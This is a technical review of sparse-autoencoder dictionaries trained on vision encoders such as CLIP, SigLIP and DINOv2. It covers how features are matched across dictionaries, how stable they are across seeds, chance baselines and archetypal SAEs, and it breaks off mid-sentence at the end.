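# Shared features in sparse dictionaries of different vision models

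## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for two to share a feature

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which other programs use to classify, search or describe the image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much smaller network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands, called a dictionary. A feature is one direction in the dictionary, together with the coefficient the SAE gives it on each vector. Some features respond to things a person can name, such as the colour blue, a curve or a dog's face. Researchers don't yet know whether vision encoders trained on different data and for different purposes yield the same features, partly because "the same feature" can mean several things.

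### The vision encoders and their training

Most of the encoders in these comparisons are vision transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Many ViTs add one more vector, the class token, to represent the whole image. Each layer then updates every vector using information from the others. Here, a token means one of these vectors at one layer. It has 768 coordinates in ViT-Base, 1,024 in ViT-Large and 1,280 in ViT-Huge.

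The oldest way to train a ViT is with labels. A classifier on top of the class token predicts what the image shows, and training adjusts the whole network until the predictions fit the labels. The images and labels usually come from ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

CLIP learns from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. A vision encoder turns each image i of a batch into a vector uᵢ, a text encoder turns each text j into a vector vⱼ, and both vectors have length one. Training raises the cosine of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. With a learned scale t, the loss is

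L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(t uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t uᵢ·vⱼ) ) + log( exp(t uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t uⱼ·vᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm asks which text in the batch belongs to image i, and the right-hand one asks which image belongs to text i. SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) presented in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, drops this competition within the batch. It treats every image and text as a separate yes-or-no question:

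L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( sᵢⱼ (t uᵢ·vⱼ + b) )

Here σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the sign sᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. The learned offset b starts at −10 because false pairs are much more common.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 at Meta by self-distillation on 142 million images, without labels or text. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and each turns its class token into a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes. The student's loss is −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ is the teacher's distribution and pₛ is the student's, so the student learns to predict the teacher's distribution from a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. A similar loss applies to individual patches, some of which are hidden from the student, and trains the student to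 match the teacher's outputs for those hidden patches.

These objectives reward different things. Training a classifier on 1,000 classes does not reward it for distinguishing two photographs of the same class. Training on captions rewards an encoder for recognizing whatever people write about pictures, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to read printed text and guess where a photograph was taken. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so an encoder trained on them may not learn fine detail. DINOv2's patch loss rewards detail at every location. There are also reasons to expect overlap in the encoders' features. They often share the ViT design, and Meta's team assembled DINOv2's training images by searching the web for pictures similar to those in curated collections, including ImageNet. Agreement between DINOv2 and an ImageNet classifier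 could therefore come partly from shared data.

### How an SAE rewrites a token

Let x be a token with d coordinates and let the dictionary have m features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a form called TopK, first on language models:

z = TopK( E(x − b) )

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The matrix E has one row per feature, and that row determines how strongly the feature responds to the token. TopK keeps the k largest responses and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. The second line is the linear decoder, which multiplies each direction dᵢ by its coefficient zᵢ and adds up the results and a learned offset b. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. An older form keeps all positive responses and adds a penalty λ Σ|zᵢ| to the loss to push most of them to zero, but the penalty also shrinks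 the remaining coefficients. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly.

The usual measure of how much of the tokens an SAE captures is

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean token. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 0. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, report an average of about 0.8 for SAEs trained on DINOv2 alone and 0.7 for SigLIP and a supervised ViT. So between a fifth and a third of the variance lies outside the dictionary, and a comparison of dictionaries is silent about it. Nor does a high R² prove that the features are real. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything, simply by scattering directions densely through the space, and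 would reveal no structure at all.

Dictionaries are normally overcomplete, with m larger than d. Thasarathan and colleagues, for example, used 6,144 features for tokens of at most 768 coordinates, at least eight times as many. With d independent directions, there is exactly one way to write a given token. Adding more directions allows infinitely many ways, and only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. Sparsity does not necessarily leave a single solution. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that training twice with the same recipe but different seeds can give sharply different dictionaries.

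A feature in this sense is a mathematical object that may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an overcomplete, sparse dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions is not guaranteed to have features that make sense to people. In their experiments on vision SAEs, the standard quality measures did not correlate with one another or with a score of how well a language model could explain the features.

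### Why single neurons are not the unit of comparison

A neuron, or single coordinate of the tokens, often responds to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a reason to use an SAE, even though comparing neurons one by one would be simpler. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron contributes to several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, writes this as m ≫ d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of dimensions.

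Two networks can then hold identical features even when their individual neurons don't match. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how much this lowers the correlation between neurons. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, one network gives each feature its own neuron, and a neuron in the other network mixes three features equally. That neuron's correlation with any neuron in the first network is at most 1/√3, about 0.58, or 1/√n if it mixes n features. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1,2), (3,4) and the other as (2,3), (4,5), the best-matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

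Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks on artificial data with 64 known features. The two networks in each pair differed only in their seed. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5, even though the comparison covered only features that both networks represented. When they replaced the neurons with SAE codes, agreement rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, coming near the maximum of 1 at 32. With 8 neurons agreement fell, which they attribute to the two networks having few features in common. At least in this artificial setting, comparing neurons understates how well the two networks' features agree.

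### Cosines inside one encoder, responses across two

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same vision encoder have directions in the same space, so the cosine of the angle between two of these directions, called the decoder cosine, is meaningful. A decoder cosine of 1 means that both features add the same vector to a token, except possibly for its length, and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular.

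Cosine similarity cannot measure whether two different vision encoders share a feature. The encoders may differ in size, and the cosine between a vector with 768 coordinates and one with 1,024 is undefined. Even equal sizes do not solve the problem. If the 768 coordinates of one encoder are renumbered and its weights are rearranged to match, it computes exactly what it did before. The directions in all dictionaries trained on it are renumbered in the same way, so the cosines among them stay the same. But their cosines with the directions of a second encoder, which has not been renumbered, change completely, even though both encoders still compute the same things.

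The encoders do have the images in common. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) therefore compares features by their coefficients over the same set of images, which should correlate if two features from different networks encode the same information. A patch-by-patch comparison also requires the patches to line up. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, DINOv2 produces 256 patch tokens and a class token, while the SigLIP model in these studies produces 196 patch tokens and no class token. Thasarathan and colleagues dropped the class tokens and interpolated DINOv2's grid to SigLIP's coarser one.

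The drawback is that the result depends on the images. If boats and water appear only together in the collection, a boat feature and a water feature will correlate almost perfectly at the level of whole images, and separating them requires images that show one without the other.

### Same direction, same activity, same effect

Two features can match in three ways. They may point in the same direction. They may be active on the same inputs, with coefficients that rise and fall together. Or removing either one may change the encoder's output in the same way. Researchers test for this third kind of match by ablation. They subtract the feature's coefficient times its direction from every token of a layer, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes. The three properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

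Two features can have the same direction but activate on different patches and have different effects when ablated. For example, suppose two SAEs, P and Q, trained on the same layer, each contain a feature with exactly the same direction, so their decoder cosine is 1. On four patches of a photograph, the coefficients are 3, 4, 0, 0 for P's feature and 0, 4, 3, 0 for Q's. The cosine between these two lists is 16/25, or 0.64, because each feature is active on a patch where the other is not. Ablating P's feature changes the first patch but not the third, and ablating Q's does the reverse. The squared difference between the two edits is 18 and the squared size of P's edit is 25, which gives a relative squared error of 0.72.

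Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives the general formula for this error at the layer where the edit takes place:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of coefficients, and r is the ratio of their lengths. In the example, r = 1, c = 1 and ρ = 0.64, which again gives an error of 0.72. The error is small only if all three numbers are near one. It can also be large when the coefficients match but the decoder directions differ. For example, two features could be active equally strongly on exactly the same patches of a zebra, while one adds a direction for stripes and the other adds a perpendicular direction for animals. Then r = 1, ρ = 1 and c = 0, so the error is 2.

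Li also tested the gap on real encoders, using altered copies of trained SAEs. Each copy kept every direction but shuffled the rows of E among the features, so each direction responded to the wrong tokens. All 640 pairs of original and copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1. Li counted an ablation as reproduced if the squared difference between the original's and the copy's changes to the encoder's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original's change, and no pair met that bound.

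Comparisons across two vision encoders can't use "same direction", for the reason given above, so they rely mostly on "same activity". They could in principle use "same effect", but the encoders' outputs also lie in different spaces, so this requires something that both encoders feed into, such as a prediction of the image's class.

### One-to-one matching

To compare whole dictionaries, researchers first have to match their features. They usually do this one-to-one, giving each feature in one dictionary exactly one partner in the other so that the sum of the similarities is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every possibility. Researchers can measure similarity by the cosine between decoder vectors, or by the correlation of coefficients if the dictionaries belong to different vision encoders. Fel and colleagues define the stability of two dictionaries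 as the mean cosine of the matched pairs.

Take three features A1 to A3 against three features B1 to B3, with invented cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. Its cosines total 1.77, with a mean of 0.59. Starting instead with A1 and B1, the pair with the highest cosine in the table, leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30 and A3 with B3 at 0.12, for a total of 1.32. Compared with that pairing, the best one lowers A1's cosine by 0.05 but raises A2's by 0.50.

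That mean doesn't represent any of the pairs well, since two are close matches and the third exists only because A3 had to be matched with something. Many studies therefore also count the pairs above some threshold, here two of three at 0.7. A looser method matches each A feature to the most similar B feature, even if that B feature is already matched. A1 and A2 would then both be matched to B1 and A3 to B2, and the mean would rise to 0.65 with no change in the dictionaries, so figures from the two methods are not comparable. One-to-one matching is also strict about split features. If one SAE has a single feature for dogs and the other has split it into two, only one of the halves can be matched to the dog feature, and the other has to be matched to something else.

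### What chance alone would give

Even a dictionary of random directions will contain one that is somewhat aligned with a given feature. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of m such cosines is near √(2 ln m / d). For m = 6,144 and d = 768, this is √(17.4/768), or about 0.15.

The estimate agrees with *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013), which proves that among n random directions in p dimensions, the largest squared cosine of any pair is about 4 ln n / p. There are roughly n²/2 pairs, and 2 ln(n²) = 4 ln n, so this is the same rule applied to more comparisons. For all pairs between two random dictionaries of 6,144 features, it gives a largest cosine of about 0.21.

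Learned directions are not spread evenly over the space, however, so two unrelated features may point in similar directions just because the token vectors do. Thasarathan and colleagues used a fairer baseline, which reproduces some of that unevenness. They drew random vectors with the mean and variance of each trained dictionary and matched those. The share of matched pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 was 0.00.

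Two directions can be much more similar than chance would predict and still be far apart. At d = 768, a cosine of 0.5 is almost 14 standard deviations above zero, too high to be due to chance, but the directions are 60 degrees apart. Correlations between coefficients need a separate baseline, because the correlation expected by chance depends on how often the features are active and which images the researchers chose.

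## How much a dictionary changes when only the seed changes

The agreement between two dictionaries of the same encoder, trained with different seeds, sets a practical ceiling for comparing two encoders through separately trained dictionaries. Suppose half of the features in an SAE trained on CLIP have a counterpart in one trained on DINOv2. If a second CLIP SAE, trained identically except for the seed, recovers only half of the first one's features, then 50% is about as much agreement as the comparison could have shown, even if the encoders had every feature in common.

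The seed can set both the SAE's starting weights and the order of its training data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that studies differ in which of these they vary. The two language-model studies described below vary only the starting weights, which is enough to produce different dictionaries.

### Repeated runs on the same encoder

Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2, SigLIP, a ViT and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet50. For four of these encoders, they measured stability, defined as the mean decoder cosine of the matched pairs, at five levels of sparsity, with four runs that differed only in the seed. Perturbing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the differences between runs, since each pass through ImageNet gave the DINOv2 SAEs over 250 million tokens.

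These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features:

| Method | R² | Stability | Highest cosine within one dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE with a penalty on coefficients | 0.84 | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.55 | 0.933 | 0.999 |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. The last two methods are forms of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), an older technique that approximates the table of all tokens as a product of a code table and a dictionary. Their dictionaries change much less between seeds than those of SAEs, but they reconstruct the tokens much less accurately. Fel and colleagues designed archetypal SAEs, which build each direction from averages of data points, to combine NMF's stability with the accurate reconstruction of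 SAEs.

Some of the older methods' lead may come from geometry. In the Semi-NMF dictionary, a single axis accounts for about 19% of the squared length of all the directions, compared with 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. (These shares follow from the stable ranks of 5.38 and 141.6 that Fel and colleagues report.) When directions lie close to one axis, even unrelated features have fairly high cosines. Brzozowski and Chung show how this can arise in DINOv2. When they grouped its tokens into clusters, the cluster centres had a mean cosine of 0.298 with one another, which fell to about zero after they subtracted the average token. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their data, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

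The TopK figure does not seem to depend on this. Brzozowski and Chung centred the data, trained TopK SAEs from random starting weights on DINOv2 patches from rabbit pictures, and got a mean matched cosine of 0.567.

### What a mean cosine of 0.54 can mean

A mean stability of around 0.5 doesn't establish how many concepts remain in a second run. Fel and colleagues interpret it, as a first approximation, to mean that half remain and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. But the mean would also be about 0.5 if every feature had rotated by 60 degrees, so that none remained.

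Suppose that the features that return have a cosine of 0.9 with their partners, and that the others score 0.14, roughly the best match expected by chance among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions. A mean of 0.542 then implies that 53% of the features return. If instead every pair scored 0.542, no feature would pass a threshold of 0.7. Fel and colleagues' results rule out the second case, because the closest pair of TopK features had a cosine of 0.993. But they describe features as either the same or perpendicular between runs, and one of their own examples is neither. The second most important feature for rabbits in one run had a cosine of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another.

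Results from language models show how the similarities are distributed, which a mean does not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small language model. The cosines of the matched pairs formed two peaks, one high and one low. They matched the features once by decoder directions and once by the rows of the encoder matrix E, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this definition, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B.

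Adding more runs only slowly reduces the share of features found in a single run. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Many of these features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in another run responded to fragments of words and had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it.

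There is similar evidence from vision. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 12,288 features on CLIP. In the type of SAE with a penalty on coefficients, about 4,000 features, a third of the dictionary, had a mean cosine above 0.7 with their matches in two other runs. This threshold only roughly separates the same feature from different ones. In another set of CLIP dictionaries, a feature for hearts and romance had cosines of 0.90 and 0.70 with its matches, though all three responded to the same motif.

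### Common features repeat better than rare ones

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked at which features fail to repeat. They trained five SAEs with different seeds on embeddings from SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, with one vector for each image or caption in the COCO dataset. Each SAE had 4,096 features and used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active features for a whole batch instead of for each input.

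The mean stability was 0.16, far below the figures for DINOv2. The researchers then ranked the features of each run by energy, which is a feature's average coefficient over all inputs:

energyᵢ = mean of zᵢ

The top 512 features, an eighth of the dictionary, accounted for about 99% of the total. When the researchers compared only the top 512 from each run, stability rose to 0.92.

If 512 pairs average 0.92 and all 4,096 average 0.16, the other 3,584 features can average at most about 0.05. That is lower than the average for random directions of length one, which would be roughly 0.1 in a space of about a thousand dimensions. One possible reason is that the paper's definition allows directions shorter than one, which would lower their scores whatever their angle. The figure of 0.16 is therefore hard to compare with results from other studies, but the contrast between common and rare features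 is too large to be explained by length alone.

Rare features can be meaningful. Papadimitriou and colleagues found some for yaks and for Valentine's Day hearts, while the high-energy features included "red" and "two women". This matters for comparing encoders, because differences in training could well show up in specific, rarely used features. A comparison that weights features by energy has a high ceiling but captures little about the rare ones. The figure of 0.92 also doesn't carry over directly to SAEs trained on images alone, since almost all of the energy in this study belonged to features that responded only to images or only to captions.

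In language models, how often a feature is active is also less closely related to how many runs it appears in. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features appeared in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but many features found in only one run were active more often than some features found in all nine.

### A ceiling for comparisons across encoders

Comparisons across encoders rely on coefficients, so their ceiling depends on how well the coefficients repeat between seeds. Choi and colleagues measured this, along with decoder cosines, on CLIP and DINOv2. They trained SAEs on tokens from about 1.2 million ImageNet images, at three dictionary sizes (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features) and three sparsity levels (about 32, 64 and 128 active features), with three seeds for each combination. They matched features by decoder cosine and then correlated the coefficients of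 each pair. These are the averages over the nine settings:

| SAE type | CLIP, cosine | CLIP, correlation | DINOv2, cosine | DINOv2, correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, in which the first features have to reconstruct the token without the later ones. Two encoders with identical features might show a mean correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 through Matryoshka SAEs, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 through TopK SAEs. These are rough ceilings, since a matching that maximized the correlations directly would score at least as high. They also depend on the settings. The TopK correlations had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the nine CLIP settings and 0.17 across those for DINOv2.

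Researchers disagree about whether TopK makes SAEs less stable than the older penalty does. Fel and colleagues found that it does on DINOv2, and Paulo and Belrose found the same on language models. But in Choi and colleagues' vision experiments, TopK coefficients repeated better than penalty coefficients, at 0.63 against 0.53 on CLIP and 0.69 against 0.61 on DINOv2. Brzozowski and Chung describe a similar conflict between language-model studies and mention one suggested explanation, that the SAEs differ in how many features never activate.

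Duplicate features can also raise the score, because a direction that appears several times in both dictionaries counts as several successful matches. Choi and colleagues tested a version of their method that produced many near-copies on CLIP and had a mean cosine of 0.85. When they removed 41% of the features as duplicates, the mean fell to 0.78.

### Why two runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Some of these solutions may be equally good. Suppose that a red patch has the token r and a red, round patch has the token r + o, where r and o are perpendicular and equally long, and that no patch is round without being red. One dictionary could contain the directions r and o, and another r and r + o. With two active features allowed per token, both dictionaries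 have zero reconstruction loss, even though the cosine between o and r + o is only 0.71.

The training process can preserve such accidents. If A is the table of tokens, Z the codes and D the dictionary, each step of gradient descent moves the dictionary in proportion to

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The first term pulls each direction towards the tokens on which its feature is active. The second subtracts what the current directions already explain, so it depends on the dictionary's earlier state and ultimately on the seed. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second term may dominate when the codes vary a lot, but they do not test this explanation.

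In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung identify two more ways SAEs can vary. Doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and the matrix E can vary independently of the dictionary. E is the more likely source of differences between runs, because rescaling alone cannot lower a cosine and many SAEs fix the length of their directions anyway. Choi and colleagues tested how much error E introduces into the coefficients, using artificial data made from 3,072 known directions. They kept a trained TopK dictionary fixed and recalculated the coefficients separately for each data point, which raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.86 to 0.95. Since the coefficients determine how the dictionary changes during training, the researchers suspect that these errors contribute to differences between runs.

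Rare features also lowered stability in their artificial data. With 3,072 equally common true directions, TopK dictionaries from different seeds had a mean matched cosine of 0.97. This fell to 0.69 when a few directions were very common and most were rare, to 0.67 when the number of equally common directions was doubled, and to 0.51 when both changes were combined. Every data point was a sum of directions from a fixed list, so low stability does not prove that an encoder has no definite features.

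A rare feature contributes little to the total loss, and a dictionary has limited room. If an encoder had 10,000 equally rare features and each SAE learned a random 3,000 of them, two SAEs would share only about 900, or 30% of each dictionary, even if every feature they learned was real.

Agreement between seeds does not prove that the features are right. In the same experiments, an SAE that picks its active features one at a time reached a mean cosine of 0.56 between seeds but only 0.20 with the true directions, and its dictionaries contained hundreds of duplicates. Across the methods and settings, though, agreement between seeds and agreement with the true directions had a correlation of 0.90.

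Feature splitting may also cause some of the differences between seeds because, as Li notes, one-to-one matching can't pair one feature with the several it splits into. In CLIP dictionaries that Choi and colleagues trained with their own method, a golden retriever feature in a small dictionary corresponded to six features in a larger one, for things such as fur, tails and muzzles. The six had cosines of about 0.5 with one another and 0.65 to 0.75 with the broad feature. If the broad direction were the average of six directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5, its cosine with each would be √(3.5/6), or 0.76, which is close to the observed range. But this example compares dictionaries of different sizes, and in ordinary TopK SAEs the retriever feature hardly changed between sizes, with a cosine of 0.98. It is therefore uncertain how much splitting contributes to the differences between seeds in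 ordinary vision SAEs.

The last proposed cause is that some properties have no natural divisions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model represents colour, temperature and age along smooth curves or surfaces. An SAE can cover such a shape with features that each respond to a limited range of values, and many different divisions may work equally well. If edge orientation traced a circle in the token space, for example, one run might place four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around the circle, and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315. The best-matched pairs would then have a cosine of 0.71. With eight evenly spaced features per run, they would have a cosine of at least 0.92, although the matched features could still respond to somewhat different orientations. Shifts like these can explain moderately similar pairs,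 but they don't easily explain pairs with cosines near zero.

### Subspaces that recur when single features do not

If runs divide up the same region of the token space differently, the region itself should recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7:

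pᵢ = (number of other runs with a match for feature i) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Around 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The researchers call these groups stable and unstable. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

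Together, the unstable directions occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often choose different directions within the same subspace. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

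The real subspaces have far more dimensions than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random subspace of 460 dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so two subspaces of this size overlap a great deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism but don't show that it causes all the instability.

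They also repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The text, network design and SAE recipe were the same, but most of the stable features disappeared and unstable ones dominated. So the agreement between seeds in the trained GPT-2 depended on what the network had learned, not only on the input text or the SAE recipe. Scores for automatically generated explanations did not reveal the difference, because features from the random network could also score highly. A vision encoder would need its own control, since an untrained network might preserve enough of an image's colours and edges for some features to repeat across seeds.

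## Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

A method whose dictionaries repeat across seeds would raise the maximum similarity that can be measured between encoders. Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE for this purpose and reported a large gain in stability. Brzozowski and Chung attribute that gain to how the training runs start. Researchers have since tried other methods, with more modest results.

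### How an archetypal SAE builds its directions

In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere in the token space, including regions where the encoder never puts a token. Fel and colleagues allow only weighted averages of real tokens. They took the idea from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. If A is the table of tokens, the dictionary is

D = WA

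Each row of W contains one feature's weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The set of all weighted averages of the tokens with such weights is the convex hull of the tokens. For three tokens, it is the triangle with those tokens at its corners.

This is impractical at full scale, since ImageNet gives over 250 million DINOv2 tokens and each feature would need a weight for every one of them. The researchers therefore first run k-means, an algorithm that sorts the tokens into clusters, and keep only the average of each cluster, called its centroid. With 32,000 centroids in a table C, the dictionary becomes

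D = WC

Training leaves C fixed and adjusts W and the matrix E that computes the coefficients. At each step, the program sets negative weights in W to zero and divides each row by its sum. A feature might have a weight of 0.7 on one centroid and 0.3 on another, which gives it the direction 0.7c₁ + 0.3c₂.

Centroids are averages, so they lie inside the cloud of tokens, and their convex hull misses the most extreme tokens. The relaxed archetypal SAE makes up for this with a small free correction for each feature:

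D = WC + Λ

No row of Λ may be longer than a chosen bound δ. Setting δ to zero gives the strict version, and a larger δ lets the directions move further from the hull.

On DINOv2 with 2,000 features, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.927, against 0.542 for a TopK SAE, with almost the same R² (0.893 against 0.895). It also did better on two tests that don't involve seeds. The first used collages of four objects and measured how accurately a single feature could indicate whether each kind of object was present. Accuracy was 0.94 on DINOv2, against 0.81 for TopK, and 0.96 on SigLIP, against 0.83. The second measured how closely the dictionary's directions matched those a classifier uses for its classes. For a ViT and 32,000 features, the average best match rose from 0.29 to 0.50 with δ = 1.

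### Every run starts in the same place

In the published recipe, W starts as the identity matrix, so each feature starts as the centroid with the same index. Brzozowski and Chung point out that all runs use the same centroids. Two archetypal dictionaries are therefore identical before training, and only the starting values of E and the order of the data can make them differ. The standard SAEs in the comparison start from random directions, so they can only come to agree through training.

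To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start, Brzozowski and Chung ran the example from Fel and colleagues' published code, which trains on DINOv2 tokens from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Pythia 160M. In one condition, they started the directions at the centroids but let them move freely during training. In another, they gave a standard TopK SAE the same start. Distance here is one minus the mean decoder cosine of the matched pairs, so a lower distance means more stable directions.

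| Condition | DINOv2, distance | Pythia, distance | DINOv2, R² | Pythia, R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE without the constraint | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |
| Standard SAE, started from centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

The last two rows have identical results because they are the same computation written in two ways, so they count as one experiment. On DINOv2, starting from the centroids cut the distance from 0.433 to 0.068 and hardly changed R². Adding the archetypal constraint as well increased the distance to 0.243, so the constraint can't be what made the runs agree in this setting. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids lie in dense parts of the token space, so the directions don't have to move as far and the order of the data matters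 less.

The better scores on collages and classifier directions don't depend on agreement between runs. But Fel and colleagues did not include a standard SAE initialized from centroids in those comparisons, so that initialization could explain some of the improvement too.

### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement between two runs at the end of training, and "stabilization" for the movement of two runs towards the same dictionary from different starting points. Stability is easy to produce artificially, since two runs with the same seed and data order agree perfectly, as do two dictionaries that start the same and never change. Stabilization is better evidence about the encoder, because something in the tokens must be making the runs converge.

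They tested for it by measuring the distance between two runs throughout training, on Pythia 160M with 4,096 features. Here they compared each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, without one-to-one matching. Archetypal SAEs with the usual start stayed about zero apart the whole time. When they randomised the weights in W and the corrections in Λ, the two dictionaries started about 0.88 apart and were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Standard TopK SAEs with random starts came within 0.17 of each other.

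Brzozowski and Chung describe this as convergence at roughly half the rate. That description fits the distance remaining between runs, but not the distance covered. By the estimate for chance matches, random dictionaries of this size would start about 0.85 apart, so the distance fell by about 0.68 in the standard runs and 0.53 in the archetypal runs. The archetypal SAEs also stabilized, but less than the standard ones and with the help of a shared set of centroids.

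Starting every run from the same centroids can make comparisons across encoders misleading. Suppose a researcher starts every CLIP dictionary from one set of CLIP centroids and every DINOv2 dictionary from one set of DINOv2 centroids. Repeated runs on either encoder will agree closely, which suggests a high ceiling for agreement between the encoders. But the CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries start from different centroids, so arbitrary differences between those starts can still lower the agreement. To measure the real ceiling, the researcher would also have to vary the start within each encoder, for example by running k-means again on a different sample of images.

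### How the average token inflates cosines

A second problem is that unrelated centroids can have a high cosine. The cosine depends on the angle between two directions measured from the origin of the token space, so if the tokens form a cloud far from the origin, every centroid points roughly towards the cloud. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far apart.

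Write two centroids as μ + a and μ + b, where μ is the average token and a and b are the parts that distinguish them. If a and b have the same length s and are perpendicular to each other and to μ, the cosine is

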